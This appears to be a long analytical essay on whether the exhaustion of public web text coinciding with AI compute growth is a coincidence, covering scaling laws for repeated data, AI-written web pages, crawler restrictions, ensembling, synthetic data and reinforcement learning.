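The 40-year window is implausible. At its lower end, people would have written less public text than GPT-3 alone used in training. To reach its upper end, everyone alive would have needed to type eight hours a day for about 55 years. The 20-year window is generous but possible. Its lower end is a little less text than RefinedWeb contains, and its upper end would take everyone alive about six months of full-time typing. With a 10-year window, the range is from less than a third of Common Crawl to somewhat more than the whole-web estimate. One in five is therefore cautious, and two in five is just as defensible.

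These windows also depend on the question being asked at a random time, and it wasn't. Nobody had much reason in 2010 to ask whether developers would run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2022 essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that good training data would soon be a bottleneck, and a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI. By then the largest datasets were so big that the supply of text was only a few years from running out.

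This matters because the gap between the largest training run and a year's chip output was already known. Sevilla's figure for a year of H100s was 200 times the compute used for Gemini Ultra. A run on all the text would be within a factor of five of that output if it used between 40 and 1,000 times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, developers would reach that range in 2.5 to 4.6 years, so anyone who asked in 2024 would have seen a match if the text was due to run out in that window. If people raise the subject only when the limit is within five years, and every date in those five years is equally likely, the chance of a match is 43%. If they start to worry ten years ahead, it is 21%.

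The freedom to choose what to compare also makes a chance match more likely. If there had been a thousand times too few H100s for a match, people might have switched to the installed base or to another stock of text. With two independent comparisons, each with a one-in-five chance of a match, the chance of at least one match is 36%, and with three it is 49%. The measures in the 2024 table are far from independent, since the installed base and the year's sales differ by only a third, so the effective number of independent comparisons is probably closer to two than to 20.

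Chance alone would therefore produce a match like Sevilla's between a fifth and a half of the time. Such a match is weak evidence even for a theory under which text and chip output had to match. It should raise the odds in favour of that theory at most fivefold if chance produces a match a fifth of the time, and at most double them if chance produces one half the time.

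## Whether the growth of text and the growth of compute are causally linked

If the match is more than a coincidence, something must link the amount of text to the number of chips. The best-known proposed link comes from Ilya Sutskever's March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether it was odd that the data, the GPUs and the transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all language models) had appeared at the same time.

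### From smaller transistors to text and GPUs

Sutskever agreed that it was odd, but thought it less so given what drove each development. Chipmakers have spent decades shrinking transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Smaller transistors made computers better and cheaper, until ordinary people could afford them. People with computers wanted to connect them, which led to the internet, and the internet soon filled with data.

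GPUs improved over the same years because chipmakers were looking for ways to use all those transistors, and video games were one. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and the arithmetic is much the same for each pixel, so a chip with many simple calculating units working in parallel suits the job. Nvidia then opened its gaming chips to other kinds of calculation with CUDA, programming software it released in 2007. According to Sutskever, the company thought somebody might find this useful.

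Neural networks also need huge numbers of similar multiplications and additions. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image recognition model that beat its rivals by a wide margin.

That shared history is why Sutskever called the joint arrival "not a coincidence". But he conceded that GPUs might have come five or ten years later if gaming hadn't become popular. He could imagine GPUs arriving five years before or after the data, which might have left AI less ready to take off. He didn't explain why the transformer arrived when it did.

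### Why Sutskever and Sevilla can both be right

Sutskever's argument is compatible with Sevilla's claim that the match is a coincidence. A shared cause can make text and GPUs plentiful in the same few decades without making the two amounts match in a particular year.

Sevilla was right that neither the spread of the internet nor the improvement in GPUs caused the other, but he slightly overstated this when he said they were unrelated. People came online because computers and phones became affordable, and GPUs improved for much the same reason.

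Sutskever's concession shows how loose the link is. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a five-year delay would cut chip output to about a hundredth. In 2024, a compute-optimal run on all the text would have taken 2.6 times the compute a year's chips could supply. That figure would have been about 250 times if GPUs had come five years later, while a year's chips could have supplied almost 40 such runs if GPUs had come five years earlier. Sutskever's story would be just as true in either case, but nobody would have noticed a match between text and compute.

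The 2.5-fold rate comes from the AI boom, so it may exaggerate the effect of a delay. If output had grown only as fast as hardware efficiency, about 35% a year, a five-year delay would make a 4.5-fold difference and a ten-year delay a 20-fold difference. Even the 4.5-fold difference is about as large as the factor of five that impressed Sevilla.

The shared history makes a match less surprising. If GPUs could have arrived up to five years before or after the data, the crossing falls within a ten-year window, and the chance of a match is 40%. For a 20-year window, the chance is 20%. Without a common cause, we would have to allow for longer gaps, which would lower the chance further.

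A link strong enough to keep the two amounts together would have to do much more. Because compute-optimal training needs text in proportion to the square root of compute, text would have to keep up with:

√2.5 ≈ 1.58

That is growth of 58% a year. The web may have grown that fast in the 1990s, when most of its users were new, but its text now grows by at most about 10% a year. Any causal link today therefore either is too weak to keep text in step with compute or affects something other than the stock of public text.

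### What cheaper transistors still do

Cheaper transistors now affect the supplies of text and compute very differently. A person's first cheap phone brings them online, but replacing it with one twice as fast doesn't make them write twice as much. Fewer and fewer people are also left to come online as prices fall.

Chip performance per dollar continues to improve 1.49-fold each year. This accounts for a little over two fifths of the growth in chip output on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The growth in chip output that Epoch AI measures therefore comes more from investment decisions than from progress in transistors, and no similar decisions determine how much people write.

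Cheaper transistors helped both text and compute grow, so we would expect them to grow in the same era, as they did. This common cause doesn't imply that they would match in year or level, because text and chips don't respond to cheaper transistors in a fixed way that would keep text growing as the square root of compute.

### Advertising money

A second possible link is that companies that made money from the internet spend some of it on compute. A search engine is useful because there is a lot to search, and Google sells advertisements alongside the results. Its parent company, Alphabet, spends part of that revenue on AI chips and data centres.

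Alphabet's advertising revenue could cover all of its planned investment for 2026 if the company had no other costs. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports $82 billion in advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026, out of $127.6 billion in total revenue. At that rate, advertising brings in $328 billion a year. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026.

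This link makes it likely that there would be rich buyers for AI chips once the web was large. It also helps explain why a company such as Google has both a copy of the web and the chips to train on it. But we can't tell from the link how many chips those buyers would order.

Alphabet's advertising revenue grew 10.5% in a year, close to the top of the range for text. If chip spending had grown at the same rate, improvements in performance per dollar would have raised chip output by:

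1.105 × 1.49 ≈ 1.65-fold a year

Actual output grew 2.5-fold. Companies made up the difference by spending a larger share of their income on chips, borrowing, and selling AI services. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% over the same year, which Alphabet attributed to demand for AI.

Advertising revenue is also only loosely connected to the number of words online. It depends on how many people see the advertisements and what advertisers will pay, and a good part of it comes from video. Google would probably earn about as much if the web had half or twice as many pages. But the text-implied compute depends on the square of the amount of text, so training on the larger of those two webs would take 16 times as much compute as training on the smaller.

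### Methods that suit text and GPUs

Researchers choose what to work on partly by which resources they have plenty of. OpenAI once had a robotics team, and Patel asked Sutskever whether the company was right to give it up. Sutskever said it was, because most progress came from combining compute with data, and robotics offered no way to get enough data. Running even 100 robots is a giant operation, he said, and still won't produce much.

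With text, by contrast, AI companies could build on existing collections without first paying for a large data project of their own. Sevilla told Filan that software engineers had put together datasets such as Common Crawl and The Pile, a popular open collection of text, essentially in their free time.

The transformer suits GPUs in a similar way. Sutskever explained that a GPU can do several hundred arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Programmers therefore try to give it a lot of work at once. Researchers had used recurrent networks for language, but these process a passage one token at a time and leave much of a GPU idle. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. Sevilla thought its advantage over recurrent networks might appear only above a certain amount of compute. If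 so, it could not have replaced them much before GPUs were powerful enough, which would explain the part of the joint arrival that Sutskever left out.

This is a selection effect, because the leading method at any given time is likely to be one for which data and chips are both abundant. If text had been very scarce, researchers might have focused on images or simulated games, and Filan would have asked about those instead.

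But researchers only needed enough text for the chips they had at the time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 trillion that Sevilla used in his calculation. A stock ten times smaller would still have held 130 times what GPT-3 needed, and nobody in 2020 would have noticed if the stock had been a hundred times larger. The larger of these two hypothetical stocks is a thousand times the size of the smaller, and training on it would take a million times as much compute. So the choice of method explains why text wasn't already short in 2020, but it puts no upper limit on the stock.

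Developers' choice of how much text to gather has more to do with why the dates match. Sevilla thought that developers would have found more text if they had had more GPUs. If so, the size of their datasets depends on their compute as long as the web still has unused text, but more compute doesn't lead people to write more.

### When images did not keep up

Image recognition shows that even the size of datasets need not follow compute. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) looked back over the five years since AlexNet. GPUs had become faster and image models larger, but researchers were still training their models, including a 101-layer network with far more capacity than AlexNet, on ImageNet, a set of about one million labelled pictures from around 2011.

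Compute for notable AI models grew about fourfold a year in the 2010s, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. The standard image dataset didn't grow at all in that time, whereas it would have grown about thirtyfold if it had followed the square-root relation for language models.

Pictures were plentiful online, but Sun and colleagues saw the problem as a lack of larger datasets with labels that people had checked. Image models of the time learned from pictures paired with correct labels, so every extra picture meant extra human work. To get around this, the team, mostly at Google, used an internal dataset, JFT-300M, which has 300 million images and 375 million labels. A program had assigned the labels using the text and links around each picture and the behaviour of users, and about 20% of them were wrong.

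The extra images still improved performance, which rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Larger models gained more from them. On a standard test of finding objects in images, the larger dataset improved a 50-layer network by 1.87 percentage points and a 152-layer network by 3. Researchers could therefore have used more data years earlier, but the growth of GPUs hadn't led them to collect it.

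Text avoided this problem because a language model learns by predicting the next token, which the text itself contains, so nobody has to label anything. Language datasets could therefore grow with compute as soon as developers had a reason to enlarge them. Cheaper transistors had produced plenty of pictures as well as plenty of GPUs, as Sutskever's argument implies, but the largest image dataset in common use did not grow for five years. The match in dates thus depends on a training method that can use raw data.

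### Text that AI adds

Since 2022, compute has also directly affected the amount of text, because language models produce it. With twice as many chips serving customers, a developer can get twice as much text from the same model. If the web consisted of model output, its size would grow almost automatically with compute.

Part of the growth in text now depends on compute, because AI models write some web pages. Estimates of the share they write depend on whether researchers look at new pages or all pages, and whether they include pages that people wrote and AI edited.

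For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English websites that the Internet Archive first saved in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. The marketing firm Graphite ran a similar analysis of 55,400 English articles and lists, reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Gandon (2026) reports that Ahrefs, another marketing company, analysed 900,000 pages from April 2025.

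Two other teams measured the whole archive, including old pages. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked about 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026. They combined two detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before ChatGPT existed.

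| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% generated or assisted |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half mainly AI-written |
| Ahrefs, in Gandon | New pages, April 2025 | 74% at least partly, 2.5% entirely |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages from after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
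| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |

The measured share of AI-written pages depends heavily on the definition. In the Ahrefs result, nearly three quarters of the new pages contained some AI text, but only one in 40 was AI-written throughout. The last two rows also differ more than they appear to, because Visokay and colleagues put the share among English-only pages at 33%, more than three times the Pew figure. Both teams used the same open version of Pangram, so the gap probably comes from what each counted as a positive result, how they sampled pages, and the correction for AI text that the detectors missed.

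None of these measurements shows AI text on the web growing as fast as compute. Graphite found that AI articles reached 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed at about half. If the number of AI articles had kept growing 2.5-fold a year while people wrote at a steady rate, their share would have risen from half to 71% in one year. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from the European police agency Europol expected 90% of online content to be AI-generated by 2026, far above the share Graphite found among new articles.

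Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This can fit with Graphite's flat line, since Graphite looked only at new articles, while the crawls also contain shop pages, business sites and rewritten old pages. Even so, the rate of increase grew only about 1.4-fold a year between the two periods, and the share grew 1.6-fold a year, from about 11% in January 2025 to 24% in August 2026. Both rates are well below the growth in chip output, and a share can't keep growing that fast for long.

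The total output of language models has grown much faster than the part that reaches the web. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* quotes a February 2024 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Sevilla used an estimate of 40 trillion on the podcast, and noted that ten years of output at that rate would equal the amount of text on the indexed web.

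*Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 estimate that one AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the company would produce 510 trillion tokens, the central estimate for the size of the indexed web, in 51 days. People upload between 180 and 500 trillion tokens a year, including private messages, so the company's models would produce 7 to 20 times as much.

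Altman's post also estimated that people generate 100 trillion words a day in total. Thompson estimates 160 trillion, assuming 20,000 words for each of 8 billion people. Most of these words must be spoken, and the company's output equals only 5–8% of these totals. The words people type online are a better measure to compare with the stock of training text.

Google's figures are larger but harder to interpret, because they count the tokens its models read as well as those they write. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier total mainly reflected computing effort and was a poor guide to real use. If a tenth of the 2026 total was output, Google's models wrote about 10 trillion tokens a day, in line with the estimate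 that Thompson quotes. The total grew 6.7-fold in a year, faster than the world's chip output. This is possible because developers can run smaller models or move chips from training to serving customers.

Very little of this output ends up on public pages. If the results from Visokay and colleagues apply to the whole indexed web, the yearly rise of 8.1 percentage points corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens. That figure is an overestimate because it counts all the text on any page that AI helped write. Even so, it is about 1% of what one company would produce in a year at 10 trillion tokens a day. The rest is private answers, computer code and the models' working notes.

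Text written by models doesn't add to the stock of human text, though developers can train on it. Even if we counted it, and every page with AI text were an addition to the web, the total would grow only about 8 percentage points a year faster, far short of the 58% needed to keep up with chips.

AI writing might slow the growth of the stock of human-written text by replacing pages that people would have written. Suppose the stock would otherwise grow by 10% a year and AI writing replaces half of that growth. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest dataset would then match the stock in size less than three months earlier. The older text remains available because Common Crawl keeps its copies from before 2022.

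The AI pages also tend to be on sites that matter less to developers. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by how many other important sites link to them. The two lowest groups, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the increase. In August 2026, about 30% of pages on .com addresses contained AI text, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

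### Text that AI takes away

AI has also given website owners a reason to withhold their text. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined the sites behind C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl that many developers have used. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, sites holding about 5% of all C4's tokens used robots.txt to restrict their text completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28%. With sites' terms of service included, the restrictions covered 45% of C4.

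The table below shows what the effects would be if the effective stock shrank by the same proportions. The last column assumes that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

| Text lost | Compute needed for the rest | Stock runs out earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% of the original | 3 weeks |
| 28% | 52% | 4.5 months |
| 45% | 30% | 8 months |

Even the largest of these losses moves the date by less than a year. The actual effect may be smaller, because robots.txt is only a request that some developers ignore, and a developer may have copied a page before its owner objected. The restrictions matter more for new text, and for developers who start collecting late or follow the rules closely.

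Some owners sell access instead. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its users' posts. A licence doesn't create text either, but it makes the stock available to each developer depend on what that developer can afford. In this limited sense, money buys more text, and the developers with the most money also tend to have the most chips.

People have also begun to ask chatbots questions that they would once have posted in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites.

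The loss is tiny in tokens. The Pile's selection from Stack Overflow and its sister forums is about 32 gigabytes, or some 8 billion tokens, which is less than 0.01% of the effective stock. The loss could matter more for quality, since the forums contain answers that other programmers have checked, and people keep having questions about new software that they can't answer from old pages.

All these effects work against text and compute growing together. As AI improves, site owners have more reason to block crawlers and people have less reason to post, so more compute leads to less usable text. These losses also can't keep growing with compute, because a site can block crawlers only once.

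The questions still exist, but the companies that run the chatbots now hold them. Google's Gemini app had a billion users by October 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable. If each user typed 100 words a day, which is probably generous, they would write about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is nearly half as many as the roughly 100 trillion distinct good tokens on the public web, and other developers couldn't use them. But the total depends on how many people use the app and how much they type, and about one in six internet users already uses it.

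## What further compute is worth once the text has been used

After the exhaustion date, a developer can still use more compute to go over the same text again, train a larger model on it, have a model write more text, or do training that needs hardly any text. The date matters only to the extent that these uses improve a model less than fresh text would.

Researchers usually measure the improvement by a model's loss, its average error in predicting text held back from training. Hoffmann and colleagues described it with this formula:

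loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other values come from fitting the formula to training runs. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little text. The two exponents are about equal, so the two errors are also about equal in compute-optimal training. Even if repeated text taught a model nothing, a developer could therefore in principle remove up to half of the avoidable error by enlarging the model.

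That is probably too optimistic, because the formula treats model size and text as independent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a shortage of text reduces the performance of a large model more than that of a small one.

### Repeating the text

The standard estimate of the value of repeated text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained over 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

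Their repetition law converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The fitted constant R\* sets how fast repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues put it at about 15, so each repeat is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before, and repetition can't make a dataset worth more than about 16 times its size.

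The law gives these values for repeating the public web's roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text:

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillion) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillion) | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 85% |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 65% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 38% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 8% |

The effective stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes credit for repetition, and by this law developers reach it after a little over four passes through the text. At four- to fivefold growth a year, compute would grow another tenfold in 1.4 to 1.7 years. A developer who increases parameters and tokens equally would then process 3.2 times as many tokens, equivalent to 2.4 times as much fresh text as before. The next tenfold increase in compute would multiply that equivalent by only 1.6. If the law holds,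 the shortage of text would be mild for the first year or two after the exhaustion date and severe after that.

### Three laws that disagree

The law wrongly implies that more repetition can never make a model worse. In practice, a model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs with 44 passes, where their formula predicted a lower loss than the models reached.

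Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats and to the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, so it is greatest for large models. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the best choice under the 2023 law was a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while under theirs it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they tested both, the larger model predicted text better.

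Two other teams kept the form of the 2023 law but let R\* vary. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with up to 600 million parameters, some for 64 passes. They found that repeats lose value faster when there is more distinct text. In their fit, ten times as much distinct text for the same model cuts R\* by about 60%. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found the opposite, that repeats keep their value longer when a model has more distinct text per parameter.

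The next table applies all three laws to the compute-optimal run on the effective stock, with 20 trillion parameters and 100 trillion distinct tokens.

| Law | Largest model trained | R\* for this run | Most the text could be worth (trillion fresh tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 15 | 1,600 |
| Huang and colleagues | 778 million | 3.8 | 480 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 0.1 | 110 |

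With the lowest figure, repeating the text at this scale would add almost nothing after the first pass. With the highest, the equivalent of another 1,200 trillion tokens would be left to gain, three times the 400 trillion already counted. All three figures are extreme extrapolations, because the model in this run would have over 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these experiments.

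The lowest figure deserves the least weight. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to their two smallest models and predicted the larger ones, the typical error in the loss was about 8%, far more than the 0.5% that repetition added to the loss in the 2023 comparison. Huang and colleagues predicted the loss of a model three times larger than those in their fit to within 0.3%. The direction of their result also agrees with the overfitting penalty, which shrinks as distinct text per parameter grows. However, they trained for at most four passes, so their ceiling depends on how the value of repeats declines after the fourth pass, which they didn't measure.

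### Training with little text and ample compute

Repeating text in an ordinary training run is a crude way to use compute. Several teams have looked for better ways by training on a small, fixed amount of text with far more compute than a developer would normally use.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline already repeated the text and used the best model size, but it began to overfit when they added more passes or parameters. They fixed this with weight decay, a training setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The best weight decay for their largest models was over 30 times the usual value. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling).

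An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the baseline would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many, infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues also showed that a developer can serve customers without running the whole ensemble. They trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

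The saving in text was larger for mathematics. An ensemble of eight Llama models, each with 3 billion parameters and trained further on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematics, averaged 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained further on the full 73 billion tokens. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, and tuning and repetition produced a little over half of the ensemble's gain over a model trained with those settings on 4 billion tokens.

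Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went much further with repetition. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens for a total of 960 passes, saved many versions along the way, and averaged those versions' predictions. Each new version also learned from the predictions of the one before. They report a 12.9-fold saving in text relative to nanochat, a simpler reference recipe, so this figure isn't comparable with the 3.75. Their baseline, an ordinary ensemble, already saved about tenfold by the same measure.

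Other researchers trained diffusion language models, which predict tokens hidden at random positions instead of the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two approaches on repeated text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, for the equivalent of about 150 passes. It overtook a next-token model trained under the same conditions.

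Much of this advantage may come from weak settings for the ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced it on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was slightly lower, at 3.42. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes the gain mainly to hiding tokens at random, which can also be done in ordinary training. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to an ordinary model helped but did not close the gap. The two groups worked at different scales, so it remains unclear whether better settings would close the gap at 10 billion tokens.

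Xu and colleagues then also hid some tokens from the ordinary model, which already had strong weight decay, and estimated that this was worth 1.3 times as much text. Huang and colleagues instead fed the model's final internal state for each token into its input for the next. This takes about 1.2 times the compute per token and reduced the text needed by up to 47% for the same number of passes. But if developers are free to choose the model size, they do slightly better by using the extra compute for a larger ordinary model.

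| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Largest model | Saving in text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble of five | 200 million | 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | Tuned recipe with repetition |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 100 million | 1.8 billion | 12.9× | nanochat recipe |
| Xu and colleagues, hidden tokens | 200–400 million | 1.4 billion | 1.3× | Strong weight decay |
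| Huang and colleagues, fed-back state | 12.5–400 per parameter | 778 million | Up to 1.9× | Same model size and passes |

Another option is pre-pretraining, in which a model first learns from artificial sequences such as formal languages. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) presents it as a competitor to strong weight decay and ensembling for using extra compute when there is no new text.

### Whether the savings carry over

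Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a saving of about fivefold each time. The curves they fitted predict that the saving would stay constant with more text, but they tested only an eightfold range of dataset sizes, and the good text on the web is about 60,000 times larger than their largest dataset.

Compute is a bigger obstacle. If each of the five models in the ensemble made 16 passes, the usual number under the recipe, the ensemble used about 1.3e20 FLOP. That is about 11,000 times the compute needed for a compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens. Growing the largest training run by that factor would take about six years at recent rates, or ten years if compute grew only as fast as chip output.

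In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25 to 400 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss at 1e19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. By adjusting weight decay to the size of the run and adding ensembling, they kept the loss falling up to 1e20 FLOP.

They also give a rule for when a second model is worth training:

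compute ≈ 14,000 × (distinct tokens)^1.9

For 100 million tokens, that is about 2e19 FLOP. For 100 trillion tokens, it would be about 6e30, over 100 times the text-implied compute. This is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that even if compute grew fourfold to fivefold a year, ensembling wouldn't be worthwhile until about three years after the largest run had enough compute for the whole stock.

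Large savings on small datasets are therefore good evidence that models can learn more from text than they do in a few passes, but weak evidence that developers can afford the extra training on web-scale datasets. Even if the full 3.75-fold saving carried over to that scale, it would equal about a year and a half of dataset growth at the 2024 trend.

### Text written by models

Developers can also use compute to write new training text. For example, a model can rephrase existing pages as questions and answers, so that the model being trained sees the same facts in different words. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rephrased web text made training about three times faster, and a 2025 study that reports a five- to tenfold speedup when about 30% of the text was rephrased. These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given quality, not how good it can become on a fixed amount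 of original text.

Qin and colleagues rephrased each document up to 16 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing had a higher ceiling than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and a lower one for models above about 190 million. Their fit implies that rephrasing is useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more. However, the model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion parameters. A developer using a much better model to write them might gain more from rephrasing, because such a model can add explanations and facts that the original page lacks.

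Training on model output can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each of several generations of a small language model on text written by the previous one. Over the generations, rare content disappeared, errors built up and the output became less like human writing, which they called model collapse. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in each generation.

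Replacing the human text is unusual, since developers can keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead added each model generation's output to the existing data, and the models did not collapse. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text, mixed that text with the 200 million real tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was clearly better than the one that wrote the text.

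The student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's text is a second, slightly different summary of the original data, and learning from both the text and the data works somewhat like an ensemble. The teacher's text adds no new facts about the world. Model-written text can therefore help models learn more from the existing stock of human text, but there is little evidence that it can keep replacing fresh text as compute grows a hundredfold.

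### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning depends much less on text. A developer gives a model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, so a developer can use more compute by allowing longer attempts or more of them, without collecting more text.

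In its 2025 work on the R1 models, DeepSeek raised its base model's score on a US mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70% using reinforcement learning alone, without any human-written solutions.

Developers rarely disclose how they divide compute between pretraining and later training. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for its base model. For its later V3.2 model, the company said that all training after pretraining used over 10% as much compute as pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

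If half of Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, training on text with the other half would require 29 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the 41 trillion implied by the total. A forecaster who calculated the text needed from total compute would therefore overstate it by 40%. The effect on dates is smaller. With an even split, the compute spent on text would reach 5e28 FLOP when the total reached 1e29, which at recent growth is five or six months later than if all compute went to text. If reinforcement learning took nine tenths, the delay would be 1.4 to 1.7 years.

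The value of this compute depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when each model had many attempts, often over a hundred, the base models solved more problems at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made successful lines of reasoning more frequent, and had narrowed the range of things the model would try.

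One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right numerical answer through wrong reasoning. When Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It reliably solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. The clearest cases were logic puzzles unlike most of what the base model had seen. Gains were smaller on tasks where the base model was already strong.

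Training that only makes a model more reliable can still be very valuable, because a model that finds an answer once in several hundred attempts is of little use to a customer. But if that is all the training does, its gains end when the model reliably does everything its pretraining made possible, and going further requires more text or a larger model. If long training runs can build new skills, as the puzzle results suggest, developers can keep improving models in mathematics and programming after the text runs out. Progress in subjects without checkable answers would still depend on what people have written.

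## What the match does and does not tell a forecaster

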